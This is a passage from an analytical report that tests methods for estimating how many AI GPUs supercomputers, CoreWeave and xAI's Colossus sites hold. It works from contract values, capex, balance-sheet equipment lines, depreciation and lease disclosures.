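| El Capitan | 14,400 | 44,544 | −68% | $7,900 |
| JUPITER | 6,900 | 24,000 | −71% | $7,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,100 | 5,448 | −6% | $23,000 |
| Hangang | 6,600 | 8,496 | −23% | $18,900 |

All four estimates are too low, two of them by a factor of more than three. The Isambard-AI estimate is close partly by luck, because it wrongly converts the contract's spending on data center modules and five years of support into GPUs. An analyst who noticed the modules and applied the 68% hardware share from Epoch AI's model of a complete site would get 3,500 GPUs, 36% too few.

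The server factor of 1.64 offsets some of that error. It comes from three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100. SemiAnalysis's price for a complete H100 server, $270,000, implies a factor of 1.38. With that factor, the cluster price falls to $35,300, and the estimate for Isambard-AI becomes 12% too high instead of 6% too low. Hangang's error shrinks to −8%, but JUPITER's is still −66%.

Patel and Nishball's H100 cluster price of $31,250 per GPU is closer in date to the Hangang contract. It gives an estimate of 8,800 GPUs, only 4% too many. But the method requires deducting maintenance first, which lowers the estimate to 7,000, 18% too few.

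Using the wrong total can also improve the estimate, because the extra money, which did not buy accelerators, partly offsets a price per GPU that is too high. At the original $41,800 per GPU, JUPITER's €500 million gives 12,700 GPUs, which is 47% too few instead of 71%. Using the 450 billion won reported for Hangang reduces the shortfall from 23% to 9%. For Isambard-AI, however, using £225 million moves the estimate from 6% too low to 21% too high.

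### Why one buyer paid three times as much as another

EuroHPC JU and the University of Bristol concluded their contracts less than three weeks apart and bought the same chip. Yet Isambard-AI cost more than three times as much per GPU. The extra items in Bristol's contract explain some of this, but even if they took up half the money, the remainder would come to $19,700 per GPU, well above JUPITER's $12,100. Storage doesn't explain it either. Isambard-AI has 25 petabytes, while JUPITER's contract included 21 petabytes of usable flash memory, a more expensive kind than disk. (Jülich bought its disk and tape storage separately.)

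The two purchases had very different terms. Bristol gave suppliers two weeks to bid, needed its first 150 GPUs within months, and received one tender. EuroHPC JU opened its competition in January 2023, received two tenders, and bought more than four times as many GPUs as Bristol did. Its award notice lists €273 million as both the initial estimate and the final value, which suggests that the bidders competed on how large a machine they could offer for a fixed sum. El Capitan's buyers also had a fixed limit. The Next Platform reported that machines bought under the same government program could cost at most $600 million each.

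JUPITER's GPUs cost far less than the market price. The Next Platform put their list price at about $22,500 each, so 24,000 of them would cost $540 million, much more than the entire contract. Assuming that 80% of the money went to GPUs, it estimated that Nvidia received $8,445 per GPU. That calculation used 29,813 GPUs, the number The Next Platform thought JUPITER would need to reach its target speed. With the 24,000 that the owner reports, the same method gives about $10,500. The timing may have helped lower the price, because JUPITER's GPUs arrived as AI companies were moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Scientific users still wanted the older chips, which are better at high-precision arithmetic.

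El Capitan's low price owes more to its buyers being early customers. In 2019 AMD had almost no share of the data center GPU market, and the MI300A did not exist. Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship*, an account by one of the other laboratories that use the machine, sums up the contract as "We buy your roadmap today". Engineers from the laboratories tested three early systems with successive generations of AMD chips and found faults in AMD's software, for which AMD at times released corrections almost weekly. AMD therefore got a prominent customer and years of testing as well as the money. The buyers also agreed the price more than four years before the machine was complete, and well before the surge in demand for AI chips.

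Development work can also raise the apparent cost of a chip. If the $600 million also covered the early systems and the shared engineering, the MI300As cost less than $13,500 each. LLNL also lists three smaller machines of the same design, whose memory capacity implies another 6,656 chips. If the contract included those, the average falls to $11,700.

The standard factors are less suitable for processors that combine a CPU and a GPU. Each MI300A contains 24 CPU cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. The server factor of 1.64 allows for CPUs and memory that a buyer usually buys separately, so applying it to a combined processor counts some components twice and makes the estimated chip count too low. The correct adjustment depends on how much of the processor's price is for the CPU, which suppliers don't disclose.

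Spending on ordinary CPUs has the opposite effect, because the estimate counts it as spending on accelerators. Lockwood's *KISTI-6* lists 800 CPU-only nodes and 20 Nvidia H200 nodes in Hangang. It also lists 2,048 GH200 nodes, probably a slip for 2,084, the total given in the same description. Four GH200s in each of 2,084 nodes and eight GPUs in each of the 20 H200 nodes add up to exactly 8,496.

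Maintenance makes up 20% of Hangang's contract. Without it, the machine cost $25,800 per GPU, still twice JUPITER's price, which includes maintenance. The Asia Business Daily reports that KISTI failed five times to find a supplier as GPU prices rose, and that the budget grew by 53% from its 2022 level. The final contract was 15% below the enlarged budget.

### Published comparisons of estimated and stated costs

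Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of about 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They used the owner's stated hardware cost where they could find one, and otherwise estimated it with the three factors in the blind test. They report that their estimates "significantly diverge" from the stated costs, and expect the true cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. The blind estimates for El Capitan and JUPITER are off by factors of 3.1 and 3.5, at or beyond the edge of that range.

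The comparison isn't a fully independent test of the formula, because Pilz and colleagues chose the 15% discount that best fit both the stated costs and outside estimates of discounts. Most of the stated costs came from public projects, some were planned rather than final amounts, and some may have included years of operating costs. For power, they found a correlation of 0.97 between their estimates and the owners' figures, but they give no equivalent number for cost.

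There is also evidence that national laboratories pay much less than companies do. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reportedly got its GPUs at close to half price, and companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the laboratories. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and has 27,648 GPUs, or about $7,200 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the machine. A 50% discount would lower the cluster price used in the blind test to $24,600, but the estimates would still be 45% too low for El Capitan and 51% too low for JUPITER.

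### Applying the results to commercial sites

Companies that buy GPUs for AI are unlikely to get such low prices. In *Lining Up The “El Capitan” Supercomputer Against The AI Upstarts*, The Next Platform compared El Capitan with a cluster for the start-up Inflection AI and doubted that Nvidia or AMD would offer deep discounts while demand far exceeded supply. The errors for Isambard-AI and Hangang are therefore a better guide to commercial purchases than those for the other two, though two machines are too few to establish a typical error.

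However, Pilz and colleagues cite analysts at Citi whose figures imply that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers. If that is right, an analyst who assumed the standard 15% discount would undercount Microsoft's chips by about 21% (0.67 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.79). A company that places a large early order with a new chip supplier might get an even larger discount, as El Capitan's buyers did.

The difference in size is harder to allow for. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion in Epoch AI's model, more than 60 times El Capitan's contract, and none of the four machines has a comparable power plant or buildings. The four cases also don't test the site share, and companies don't usually publish procurement notices listing what the money bought. Isambard-AI's notice shows that the £225 million headline figure is 28% higher than the contract with the supplier.

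## CoreWeave: a company that published both its equipment and its GPU count

CoreWeave is a cloud company in New Jersey that rents out computing power, nearly all of it for AI and most of it on Nvidia GPUs. In the filing for its March 2025 stock market listing, it disclosed how many GPUs it had, which the large cloud companies don't do. Epoch AI takes three year-end totals from the filing: 17,000 GPUs in 2022, 53,000 in 2023 and 250,000 in 2024. CoreWeave's power capacity on those dates was 10, 70 and 360 megawatts. For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity every quarter but no GPU count.

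CoreWeave's accounts are also more useful than most because they list computing equipment separately. The table comes from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, except the subtotal for assets in service.

| Property and equipment, $ million | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology equipment | 9,146 | 20,903 |
| Data center equipment and leasehold improvements | 384 | 2,842 |
| Software | 140 | 802 |
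| Furniture and other | 9 | 18 |
| *Assets in service* | *9,679* | *24,565* |
| Construction in progress | 3,201 | 9,376 |
| Gross property and equipment | 12,880 | 33,941 |
| Accumulated depreciation | −965 | −3,384 |
| Net property and equipment | 11,915 | 30,557 |

Technology equipment appears to mean servers, switches and other networking hardware, so it should be divided by a cluster price. Leasehold improvements are work that a tenant pays for in a rented building. We can use these figures to test the hardware share and the price, but not the site share, because they all cover the whole company, which had 43 data centers at the end of 2025.

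### What 250,000 GPUs cost

At the end of 2024 CoreWeave had $9,146 million of technology equipment and 250,000 GPUs, or about $36,600 per GPU. That is 4% below the $38,300 per GPU that Epoch AI's cost model implies for an H100 cluster. The comparison is fair because H100s and the closely related H200s made up nearly all of the fleet.

The two figures are not completely independent, because the model takes its H100 power figure from CoreWeave's disclosures. Using the server's specifications instead would give a price of $37,800, so the overlap makes little difference.

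Two smaller effects work in opposite directions. Some of the 250,000 GPUs may be older, cheaper models from 2022. If CoreWeave still had all 17,000 of those, and they had cost $10,000 each with their servers, the others would have cost about $38,500 each. On the other hand, CoreWeave adds interest on its loans to the cost of equipment it is still installing. This interest came to $200 million in 2023 and 2024 together, or about 1.6% of gross property and equipment.

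CoreWeave's cost per GPU is 17% above Patel and Nishball's cluster price of $31,250, but that price is from August 2025. In mid-2023 the server alone cost about $34,000 per GPU, which would leave less than $3,000 of CoreWeave's cost for the network and storage. CoreWeave added 197,000 of its GPUs in 2024, and probably paid less for them than the 2023 price.

The next table divides different amounts from the 2024 accounts by $38,300, as an analyst without the GPU count might have done.

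| Amount divided | $ million | Estimated GPUs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology equipment | 9,146 | 239,000 | −4% |
| All assets in service | 9,679 | 253,000 | +1% |
| Gross property and equipment | 12,880 | 336,000 | +35% |
| Two thirds of gross property and equipment | 8,587 | 224,000 | −10% |
| Two thirds of assets in service | 6,453 | 168,000 | −33% |

Most companies publish only the total, so the third and fourth rows are the realistic ones. Taking two thirds of the total gives a good estimate, but only by coincidence. The analyst deducts a third, or $4.3 billion, for buildings and power equipment. CoreWeave had hardly any of those, but it had a similar amount, $3.2 billion, of construction in progress. An analyst who removed the construction in progress first and then took two thirds of the rest would miss a third of the GPUs.

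The estimate also depends on the assumed price per GPU. At $31,250, technology equipment would give 293,000 GPUs, which is 17% too many, and gross property and equipment would give 412,000.

The same calculation also works with a single year's spending. CoreWeave paid $8.7 billion in cash for property and equipment in 2024 and added 197,000 GPUs, or $44,200 per added GPU. Dividing the full amount by $38,300 gives 227,000 GPUs, which is 15% too many. Dividing only two thirds of it, the standard hardware share, gives 151,000, which is 23% too few. For CoreWeave in 2024, applying the standard share therefore makes the estimate less accurate than using the full amount.

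### The buildings are mostly rented

Technology equipment made up 94% of CoreWeave's assets in service at the end of 2024 and 85% a year later. In Epoch AI's model of a complete site, servers and networking are 68% of the cost. CoreWeave's share is higher mainly because other companies own most of the buildings it uses.

CoreWeave rents data centers under operating leases, which cost it $289 million in 2024 and $825 million in 2025. Variable charges, such as utilities and security, added $55 million and $252 million. None of this rent is capex, but the leases appear on the balance sheet as "right-of-use assets", which are roughly the present value of the rent still to pay on leases that have begun. CoreWeave had $2.6 billion of these assets under operating leases at the end of 2024 and $8.2 billion at the end of 2025, probably nearly all for data centers.

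With rented property added to the assets in service, technology equipment makes up 75% of CoreWeave's total for 2024 and 64% for 2025, close to the share for an ordinary data center owner. The amounts are also plausible. In Epoch AI's model, construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt, or $10.2 billion for the 850 megawatts of capacity CoreWeave had at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's operating leases and data center equipment come to $11.1 billion. The two figures can be expected to match only roughly, because the leases are valued at the present value of about eleven years' rent rather than the cost of a building, and a lease can begin before the hall is in use.

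At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. None of that money will buy GPUs, but it can easily be mistaken for spending on chips. An analyst who treated it as capex, took 68% of it and divided by the B200 cluster price of $54,100 would wrongly add more than 480,000 GPUs. The $38.5 billion excludes one lease for a 393-megawatt site, on which CoreWeave expects to pay $13.5 to $14.4 billion over sixteen years.

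The 94% share also fell during 2025, because technology equipment grew 2.3-fold while data center equipment and leasehold improvements grew more than sevenfold and software nearly sixfold. Applying the 2024 share to the assets in service a year later would overstate the technology equipment by 11%. The share may fall further, since CoreWeave has started to build data centers itself. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the first would open later in the year.

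Even a building that CoreWeave helps to develop may stay out of its accounts. CoreWeave owns 15% of a joint venture that is building a campus in New Jersey, and a developer owns the other 85%. CoreWeave doesn't consolidate the venture, so it reports only the value of its stake ($51 million at the end of 2025), not the venture's assets. CoreWeave will rent the campus when it is finished.

CoreWeave owns nearly all of its computing hardware. Assets under finance leases, which include some data center infrastructure, made up $500 million of its $33.9 billion in gross property and equipment. The calculation would fail for a company that leased its accelerators from an outside investment vehicle.

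### 2025: an estimated count instead of a published one

CoreWeave's technology equipment rose by $11,757 million in 2025. Retirements probably don't distort this figure. Accumulated depreciation rose by $2,419 million, almost exactly the year's depreciation charge on property and equipment, so the company could have removed very little old equipment from its books.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs that year. This gives $47,600 of technology equipment per added GPU, 30% more than the average for the 2024 fleet. One would expect an increase as CoreWeave moved from Hopper to Blackwell, but this GPU count is itself an estimate, based on power capacity.

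CoreWeave added 490 megawatts of capacity over the year, ending the four quarters at 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave buys the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia sells outside China. It also assumes a delay between sale and installation, which shrinks from one quarter early in the year to about five weeks at the end. It then divides the added megawatts by its usual IT power per GPU for each model. The average per GPU is just under 2,000 watts, much closer to a B200's 2,080 than to an H100's 1,472, which suggests that most of the additions were Blackwells.

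The 90% confidence interval is 237,000 to 258,000 GPUs, or $45,600 to $49,600 each. This understates the uncertainty, because it allows for errors in Nvidia's sales figures, in the delay, and in the power needs of Blackwell servers, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave's mix of GPUs differs from Nvidia's average. CoreWeave prides itself on getting new hardware first. If it had installed only B300s, 490 megawatts would run 217,000 GPUs, at a cost of $54,200 each. If it had installed only H100s, the same power would run 333,000, at $35,300 each. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show how much the estimate depends on the mix. Epoch AI also assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power. If they are total power, the count would be lower.

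Some other evidence supports the estimate. CoreWeave's managers said that after delays in the third quarter they installed over 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI also calculated that the fleet it estimated would earn $4.93 billion at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with 80% of the GPUs rented out. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was $5.1 billion. This match supports the estimate only roughly, because the hourly rates and the 80% are assumptions too, and a larger fleet at lower rates could earn the same.

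The cost per megawatt gives a cleaner comparison, because both numbers come from CoreWeave and the GPU count isn't needed.

| | Technology equipment, $ million | Power capacity, MW | Cost per MW, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet at end of 2024 | 9,146 | 360 | 25.4 |
| Added in 2025 | 11,757 | 490 | 24.0 |
| Fleet at end of 2025 | 20,903 | 850 | 24.6 |

Epoch AI's model uses $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, which is 2% too high for the 2024 fleet and 8% too high for the 2025 additions. The model assumes that hardware costs about the same per watt from one generation to the next, and this was nearly true for the change from Hopper to Blackwell, at least at CoreWeave. An outsider can therefore convert between dollars and megawatts quite reliably, but needs to know the type of GPU to convert either into a GPU count.

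### When did the equipment arrive?

At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had $9.4 billion of construction in progress, 28% of its gross property and equipment. The accounts don't divide this into buildings and hardware. It could include anywhere from no GPUs, if it were all cables, cooling and half-finished halls, to 173,000, if it were all Blackwell clusters at $54,100 per GPU. The upper figure is about a third of the number of GPUs the company was already running.

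Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, of which 497,000 were in use. It assumes that few GPUs were waiting for power, since idle GPUs earn nothing. Its explanation doesn't quite match its total, because it describes adding 79,000 waiting GPUs to those in use, which would make 576,000. The 79,000 is probably the number that CoreWeave needed for the whole first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that only 40% of them, or about 32,000, had arrived by the end of December, which would make the total 529,000.

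Those 32,000 GPUs would have cost about $1.7 billion, leaving another $7.7 billion of construction in progress unexplained. That is a lot of construction for a company that rents most of its buildings. The preceding quarter also suggests that more hardware was in storage. Construction in progress was $6.9 billion at the end of September 2025, up $2.8 billion in three months, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026* (2025). CoreWeave then added 260 megawatts by December, which needed about $6.2 billion of technology equipment at $24 million per megawatt. Much of that equipment may already have been in the September figure, waiting for late buildings. If so, CoreWeave held more unused GPUs than Epoch AI assumes.

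CoreWeave's figures for the same quarter show that it defines capex in its own way. Converge Digest gives its capex for the quarter as $1.9 billion. Construction in progress alone grew by more than that, so the capex figure must leave out at least some of the equipment that was not yet in service. The company's capex forecast for all of 2025, $12 to $14 billion, was likewise close to the $14.9 billion increase in assets in service and much lower than the $21.1 billion increase in gross property and equipment. Equipment was still arriving during the quarter, so the $1.9 billion did not reflect a collapse in buying.

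Cash capex captured only about half of what CoreWeave acquired in 2025, because the company had not yet paid for the rest. Its "accrued purchases", for which it had recorded a debt but not yet an ordinary invoice, rose from $106 million at the end of 2024 to $5.2 billion a year later. In total, CoreWeave reports $11.2 billion of liabilities for additions to property and equipment in 2025, including equipment that the manufacturers financed. Adding its $10.3 billion of cash payments gives $21.5 billion, close to the rise in gross property and equipment.

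The table shows what an analyst would have estimated for 2025 from four measures. The price is $51,600 per GPU, which is Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt spread over its estimate of the GPUs added.

| Measure for 2025 | $ million | Estimated GPUs added | Difference from Epoch AI's 247,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | 10,309 | 200,000 | −19% |
| Rise in technology equipment | 11,757 | 228,000 | −8% |
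| Rise in all assets in service | 14,886 | 288,000 | +17% |
| Rise in gross property and equipment | 21,061 | 408,000 | +65% |

The largest of the four estimates is twice the smallest, even though all four use the same company, year and price. The last one may be right if the question is how many GPUs CoreWeave had bought, including those not yet switched on. It would then need a deduction for buildings and power equipment, but the size of that deduction can't be determined from the accounts.

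In early 2026, cash capex instead overstated the equipment added. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $7.7 billion of cash payments for property and equipment from January to March, but gross property and equipment rose by only about $7.0 billion. Accrued liabilities fell from $5.8 billion to $2.7 billion, so some of the cash paid for equipment that was already on the books in December. Adding up several quarters reduces this kind of error, but the most recent bills will always be a large part of the total for a company that doubles in size every year.

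### Working back from depreciation

Companies that don't list their equipment by type still publish depreciation. Multiplying the yearly charge by the useful life gives the average original cost of the assets a company had in service that year:

average assets in service ≈ yearly depreciation × useful life

CoreWeave depreciates its technology equipment over six years. Its depreciation in 2025 was about $2.43 billion, excluding the charge for intangible assets such as customer relationships. Multiplying that by six gives an estimate of $14.6 billion of technology equipment. This is 3% below the reported figure of $15.0 billion, the average of the amounts at the start and end of the year.

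The match is closer than the method warrants because both figures are too high. Depreciation covers all the assets in service, including software and data center equipment, which should make the estimate too high for technology equipment alone. The simple average of two year-end figures is also too high, because more than half of the year's new capacity came in the last quarter, and equipment that enters service in November has only a month or two of depreciation. If the assets grew in step with power capacity, the technology equipment in service averaged about $13.0 billion over the year, and all assets in service averaged $14.6 billion. Compared with those averages, the depreciation estimate almost exactly matches the total and is 12% too high for technology equipment.

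The total is probably a little less exact than it looks. CoreWeave depreciates some of its data center equipment over as long as twelve years, which should lower the estimate, and some software over as little as three, which should raise it. Both are still small parts of its assets. Using a single useful life would work much less well for a company that owns its buildings.

The larger problem is that CoreWeave is growing so fast that its average equipment over a year is well below its year-end total. It ended 2025 with $20.9 billion of technology equipment, so an analyst who took the $14.6 billion average as the year-end figure would miss 30% of it. For 2024 the shortfall would be 44%, since six times that year's depreciation of $861 million is $5.2 billion. Depreciation also excludes GPUs in storage.

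Quarterly figures reduce the delay. In the first quarter of 2026, depreciation was about $1.14 billion. Multiplying this by four and then by six gives an average of $27.3 billion of assets in service from January to March, a little more than the $24.6 billion CoreWeave had at the end of December.

The result also depends directly on the useful life, which CoreWeave raised from five years to six at the start of 2023. An analyst who missed the change and multiplied by five would get $12.1 billion for 2025, a sixth less.

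### The 2026 filings

CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June 2026, nearly 500 megawatts more than a quarter earlier. In its results for the quarter, CoreWeave (2026) reported net property and equipment of $46.7 billion but gave neither a GPU count nor a breakdown by asset type. Adding back depreciation gives a gross figure of about $52.6 billion, assuming CoreWeave retired no equipment.

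CoreWeave's last published count is therefore more than a year and a half old and covers perhaps a third of its present fleet. Extending Epoch AI's method gives a rough update. The 650 megawatts added since December would power 288,000 B300s or 313,000 B200s. With the 497,000 GPUs already in use, CoreWeave would have had about 785,000 to 810,000 in June. This assumes the new capacity was full and CoreWeave retired no older GPUs.

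Fortune (2026) described the $46.7 billion as "mostly made up of GPUs". That description is reasonable for investors worried about how quickly GPUs lose value, but it is risky to use for counting GPUs. At the end of 2025, technology equipment was 62% of gross property and equipment, and GPUs were only part of that equipment. Dividing all $46.7 billion by a chip price of $35,000 gives 1.3 million GPUs, at least 65% more than the estimate from power. Dividing it by the B200 cluster price gives 864,000, only 7 to 10% more than the estimate from power. Here, too, errors offset one another, because the $46.7 billion includes assets that are not computing hardware but is net of nearly $6 billion of depreciation.

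Depreciation gives another check. The charge for April to June, about $1.38 billion, implies average assets in service of $33.2 billion. If 85% of that was technology equipment, as in December, and the equipment cost $24.6 million per megawatt, CoreWeave had about 1,150 megawatts in service on average. The midpoint between its capacity at the start and end of the quarter was about 1,250 megawatts. The estimate would be lower if much of the new capacity opened late in the quarter.

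Gross property and equipment averaged about $46.8 billion over the quarter, so roughly $13.6 billion of it was not yet in service, even more than in December. It is again impossible to tell from the totals how many GPUs that included.

By November, CoreWeave had raised its 2026 capex forecast to $37 to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), up from $30 to $35 billion at the start of the year. The midpoint rose by 17%, but the number of GPUs may have risen by much less. In August, finance chief Nitin Agrawal said that CoreWeave was passing on higher component prices to its customers, and Bernstein's estimate of the cost of a Blackwell site had risen by 16% since 2025. If CoreWeave's own costs rose by as much, that would account for nearly all of the extra spending.

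## Colossus: xAI's sites in the SpaceX filings

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its prospectus, gives the number of GPUs in individual clusters at Colossus and Colossus II, xAI's two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The prospectus also separates capital spending on AI from spending on rockets and satellites, so an outsider can compare spending and GPU counts for the two sites.

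The table shows capex in millions of dollars. Installed compute power, which SpaceX calls "nameplate compute draw", is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one draws.

| Period | AI capex | Total capex | Installed compute power at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 463 | 4,415 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5,633 | 11,163 | 0.3 GW |
| 2025 | 12,727 | 20,737 | 0.8 GW |
| January–March 2026 | 7,723 | 10,107 | 1.0 GW |
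| April–June 2026 | 15,828 | 18,369 | 1.4 GW |

The capex in the last row comes from The Primer Desk, which took it from SpaceX's earnings release. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) also gives a total of $18 billion. The 1.4 gigawatt figure comes from The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

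AI accounted for 52% of SpaceX's capex from 2023 to 2025. This figure is close to the site share for the two Memphis data centers together, but slightly too high because the AI segment also includes the social network X and its computers.

### Three clusters and their megawatts

SpaceX describes three clusters already running. The last column shows Epoch AI's allowance for a complete server, before Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment.

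| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Watts per GPU | Epoch AI's server figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | About 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 1,300 | 1,275 |
| Colossus II, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1,910 | 1,840 |
| Colossus II, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2,000 | 1,980 |

The close match resolves two ambiguities, one of which is whether SpaceX is counting single GPUs. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that contains two GPUs and a CPU, so "110,000 GB200 processors" could have meant 220,000 GPUs. In that case, each module would have less than 2,000 watts, but its two GPUs need about 3,700 watts, so SpaceX must be counting single GPUs.

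The match also shows that SpaceX's megawatt figures cover only the servers. They exclude cooling and power losses, and apparently the other computing equipment that Epoch AI includes in IT power. Epoch AI interprets them the same way and lists 490 megawatts of IT power for the two Colossus II clusters, which is SpaceX's 430 megawatts multiplied by 1.14. An analyst who mistook the 560 megawatts in the table for IT power would estimate 287,000 GPUs instead of 320,000.

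### What else Colossus holds

The prospectus gives a size only for the first cluster at Colossus, and the site has grown a lot since then. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) put it at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. When Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, Converge Digest's *SpaceXAI taps Colossus 1 for Anthropic* reported more than 220,000 GPUs of the same three types. There are probably about 50,000 H200s, a figure robonomics assumes in *SpaceX* without giving a source.

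The total of 230,000 GPUs is consistent with the site's power. Based on SpaceX's watts per GPU, 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s would draw 317 megawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues put the site's power at about 300 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 276,000 H100-equivalents, but this is probably not independent support, because Epoch AI seems to have started from the same GPU counts. Its figure of 556,000 for the two Colossus II clusters works out to 2.53 H100-equivalents for each of their 220,000 GPUs. Counting 30,000 GB200s at that rate and adding 200,000 H100s and H200s gives 276,000 to the nearest thousand.

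xAI had about 450,000 GPUs drawing 747 megawatts, with 230,000 at Colossus and 220,000 at Colossus II. These figures probably describe the end of 2025, because SpaceX reports 0.8 gigawatts for that date and the total would be only 527 megawatts without the GB300 cluster. SpaceX's *DRS*, a confidential draft of the prospectus from March 2026, gives "over 0.7 gigawatts" for the two sites. The total of 450,000 is less certain than CoreWeave's published count because SpaceX has confirmed only 320,000 of the GPUs.

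### Estimating the count from the accounts

Like CoreWeave, SpaceX reports its computing hardware separately. SpaceX had $22,694 million of servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025, up from $6,892 million a year earlier. These amounts are original costs, before depreciation.

The estimate should use a cluster price that reflects the mix of chips. At the prices implied by Epoch AI's cost model, 200,000 H100s and H200s, 140,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s would cost $21.7 billion, an average of $48,200 per GPU. The next table divides several amounts by that average.

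| Amount divided | $ million | Estimated GPUs | Difference from 450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking, end of 2025 | 22,694 | 471,000 | +5% |
| AI capex, 2023–2025 | 18,823 | 391,000 | −13% |
| 68% of AI capex, 2023–2025 | 12,800 | 266,000 | −41% |
| 68% of SpaceX's total capex, 2023–2025 | 24,694 | 512,000 | +14% |

The balance-sheet line gives the best estimate. That estimate should be a little too high, because the line covers the whole company, including X's computers and any servers SpaceX uses for rockets and satellites. An analyst who didn't know the mix of chips would get a less accurate number: 593,000 GPUs if everything were priced as H100 clusters, or 387,000 if everything were priced as GB300 clusters.

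The last row is fairly accurate only by luck. Nearly half of that money went to rockets, satellites and launch sites, and including it offsets the AI hardware missing from capex.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus cost $12.9 billion and the first two clusters at Colossus II cost $18.6 billion. Both estimates equal the site's IT power multiplied by the standard $38 million per megawatt, so they can't be used to check what xAI spent.

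The same method works less well for the end of 2024. Dividing the $6,892 million by the H100 cluster price of $38,300 gives 180,000 GPUs, but 0.3 gigawatts would power about 230,000 at 1,300 watts each, or at least 192,000 after allowing for rounding. Finance leases may explain the difference. SpaceX took on $1,686 million of assets under them in 2024 and records these assets separately from property and equipment. The lease tables don't identify the assets, but if they were H100 clusters, they would add 44,000 GPUs and bring the estimate to 224,000.

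### Equipment that SpaceX had not yet paid for

In 2025 SpaceX's servers and networking equipment grew by $15.8 billion, while its AI capex was $12.7 billion. That capex also covered buildings, cooling and power equipment, so cash payments can't account for all the new hardware.

Unpaid bills explain most of the gap. At the end of 2025 SpaceX owed its suppliers $7.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. SpaceX doesn't divide this debt between AI and the rest of the company in the filing. If AI's share of the debt was the same as its 61% share of the year's capex, SpaceX owed about $4.4 billion for AI equipment. If all of that was for servers and networking, it would equal the price of 77,000 GPUs at $56,400 each, the average cluster price per GPU for Colossus II. If the entire $7.1 billion was for such hardware, it would equal the price of 126,000.

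### Chips that SpaceX sold and leased back

SpaceX also raised money by selling AI hardware and renting it back. Press reports identify the buyer as an investment vehicle run by the firm Valor and put the lease payments at about $20 billion. SpaceX describes two such deals, in November 2025 and January 2026, and lists them as related-party transactions.

In a sale and leaseback, legal ownership normally passes to the buyer. But US accounting rules don't recognize the sale if the leaseback would count as a finance lease. The seller then keeps the equipment on its balance sheet, under property and equipment, and records the money it received as a loan. SpaceX treated both deals this way. The loans stood at $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $9.0 billion in March 2026.

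So the outside vehicle may legally own the chips while SpaceX reports them as its own. The chips are probably already counted in the $22.7 billion of servers and networking, or in construction in progress if they were not yet in service.

Whether the hardware is also in capex depends on who paid the supplier. If SpaceX bought it and then sold it to the vehicle, the purchase counted as capex and the sale didn't reduce that figure. If the vehicle paid the supplier directly, SpaceX could have acquired the hardware without recording any capex.

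The accounts for 2025 suggest that SpaceX mostly paid first:

- Net property and equipment rose by $21.5 billion after roughly $5.7 billion of depreciation, so SpaceX added about $27.2 billion of assets.
- Cash capex was $20.7 billion and unpaid bills rose by $4.6 billion. Capitalized interest and staff pay added $0.3 billion, for a total of about $25.7 billion.

Capex and unpaid bills account for all but about $1.5 billion of the additions. If the vehicle had bought all $4.5 billion of hardware directly, the unexplained amount should have been at least $4.5 billion. Most of the hardware must therefore have passed through capex or unpaid bills.

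The 2025 leaseback therefore causes a capex-based estimate to miss few GPUs, perhaps 27,000 if the whole $1.5 billion was for hardware that the vehicle bought. An analyst who assumed that the leased chips were missing and added $4.5 billion for them would count about 80,000 GPUs twice.

Later deals could be different. The reported $20 billion of payments is much more than the $9.0 billion of loans in March 2026. Interest alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since these loans had an average rate of 4.4% and mature by 2030. The payments may include hardware not yet on SpaceX's balance sheet. If the remaining $11 billion was all for GB300 clusters that the vehicle buys itself, an estimate from capex would miss up to 187,000 GPUs. The true number would be lower because some of the payments are interest.

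### A construction cost mistaken for the full cost

In the March draft of the prospectus, SpaceX put the construction cost of Colossus II, which it then called MACROHARD, at $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure covers the site's first two clusters, and the draft compares it with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By May, SpaceX had removed both figures. *DRS/A #1* stated only that the costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks", and the public versions kept that wording.

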